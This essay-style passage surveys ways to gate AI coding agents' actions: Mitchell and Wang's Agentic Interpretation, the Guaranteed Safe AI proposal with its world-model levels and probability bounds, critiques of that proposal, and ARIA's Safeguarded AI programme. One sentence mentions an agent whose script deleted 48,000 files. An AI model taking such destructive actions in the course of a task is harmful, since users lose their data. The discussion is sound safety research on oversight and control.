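*Agentic Interpretation* (Mitchell and Wang, 2026) proposes a way to organize a language model's judgements when no solver can check them. For example, an analyst may want to know whether a library is safe when its source code is unavailable. The evidence may be in documentation, security advisories and version histories.

Their method divides the question into smaller claims and separately rates the evidence for and against each one as none, weak or strong. These ratings can only increase. When a claim's ratings change, the model reassesses the claims that depend on it. The process must end because the number of claims is fixed and each rating can rise at most twice.

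In an invented example, a program uses one outside library to read a payment request and another to verify its signature. A broad review finds weak evidence that the first library is safe. The model then analyzes how the parts work together and finds a possible gap, which leads to a narrower search. That search finds strong evidence that the library is unsafe, so its record now contains both weak support for its safety and strong refutation of it.

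Mitchell and Wang borrow the lattice from abstract interpretation, but a record of strong support still comes from a language model, so the claim may be false. A gate could use strong refutation to block an action and attach the whole record when it escalates one, but it could not use strong support in place of a missing proof. Mitchell and Wang leave a practical implementation and an evaluation to future work.

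### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes combining models and proofs on a much larger scale, to control advanced AI systems in the physical world as well as in software. In this proposal, a world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a bound on the probability of harm. In a gate for a coding agent, these correspond to the description of an action's effects, the policy and the static check.

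The proposal ranks world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Level 0 has no explicit model, and level 1 is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect. Most learned execution models would be at level 1. At level 3, experts fully audit a model of causes and effects, perhaps one that machine learning helped to produce. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world.

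The main objection is that a proof based on a model's prediction doesn't guarantee what will actually happen if the prediction is wrong. Suppose a learned model predicts that `make clean` deletes only `build/`, when it also deletes `src/`. A verifier could correctly prove that `src/` survives in the predicted outcome, and the user would still lose the source code.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a verifier can account for the model's uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that is safe in the model will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a coding session of 500 commands and an error rate of 0.1%, this guarantees only about 61%, though the true probability could be much higher because many errors would do no harm. Supporting the 0.1% error rate would take about 3,000 independent predictions without an error, by the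 rule of three.

They also argue that if an AI system could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, this would show that accurate world models are possible. The argument is reasonable for an AI system that intends harm, but it doesn't help with accidents. In the reported loss of 48,000 files, the agent caused the damage because it didn't understand what its script would do.

Their broadest reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. A gate can check some of these assumptions before each command, such as the version of `git`, but the ones it cannot check may still be false.

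Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model needs to be sound but doesn't need to be exact. For example, a claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the exact temperature. She also proposes monitoring the system as it runs and switching to a more cautious controller if events don't match the model.

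A commenter on Ammann's post called it "risible" to claim that sound and useful approximations are feasible. The commenter supported monitoring but said it would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. That is true only of an unconditional guarantee. If a proof depends on assumptions, monitoring can reveal when one of them fails, although the warning may come too late if the action is irreversible.

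Whether a sound model is feasible depends heavily on what it has to describe. One critique that Ammann answers gives the example of NASA's Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers could guarantee properties of its onboard software but not that it would land safely. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar distinction in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He considers some proposed proofs about biology far beyond current science. He broadly supports using AI to write formally verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

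A coding agent's local commands fall into the more promising category. A gate can also make some assumptions true instead of predicting whether they will hold. For instance, if the operating system blocks all network access, a model of the command doesn't need to describe remote servers. This doesn't work when the task is to change something on a remote server.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, the largest programme based on these ideas, which originally aimed to build support for deploying powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers". ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that it cancelled plans to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because it expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the capabilities the team would have developed. It decided to expand its tools for mathematical modelling and proof instead.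 Dalrymple, then the programme's director, suggested a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration.

Ammann's revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) moves £18 million from machine learning to these tools and makes cybersecurity the initial focus. Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme is due to end in late 2027. Ammann expects AI to take over much of the work of finding proofs, leaving people to examine the specifications and assumptions behind them. For a coding agent's gate, people would examine the policy, the command specifications and the limits of the isolated copy.
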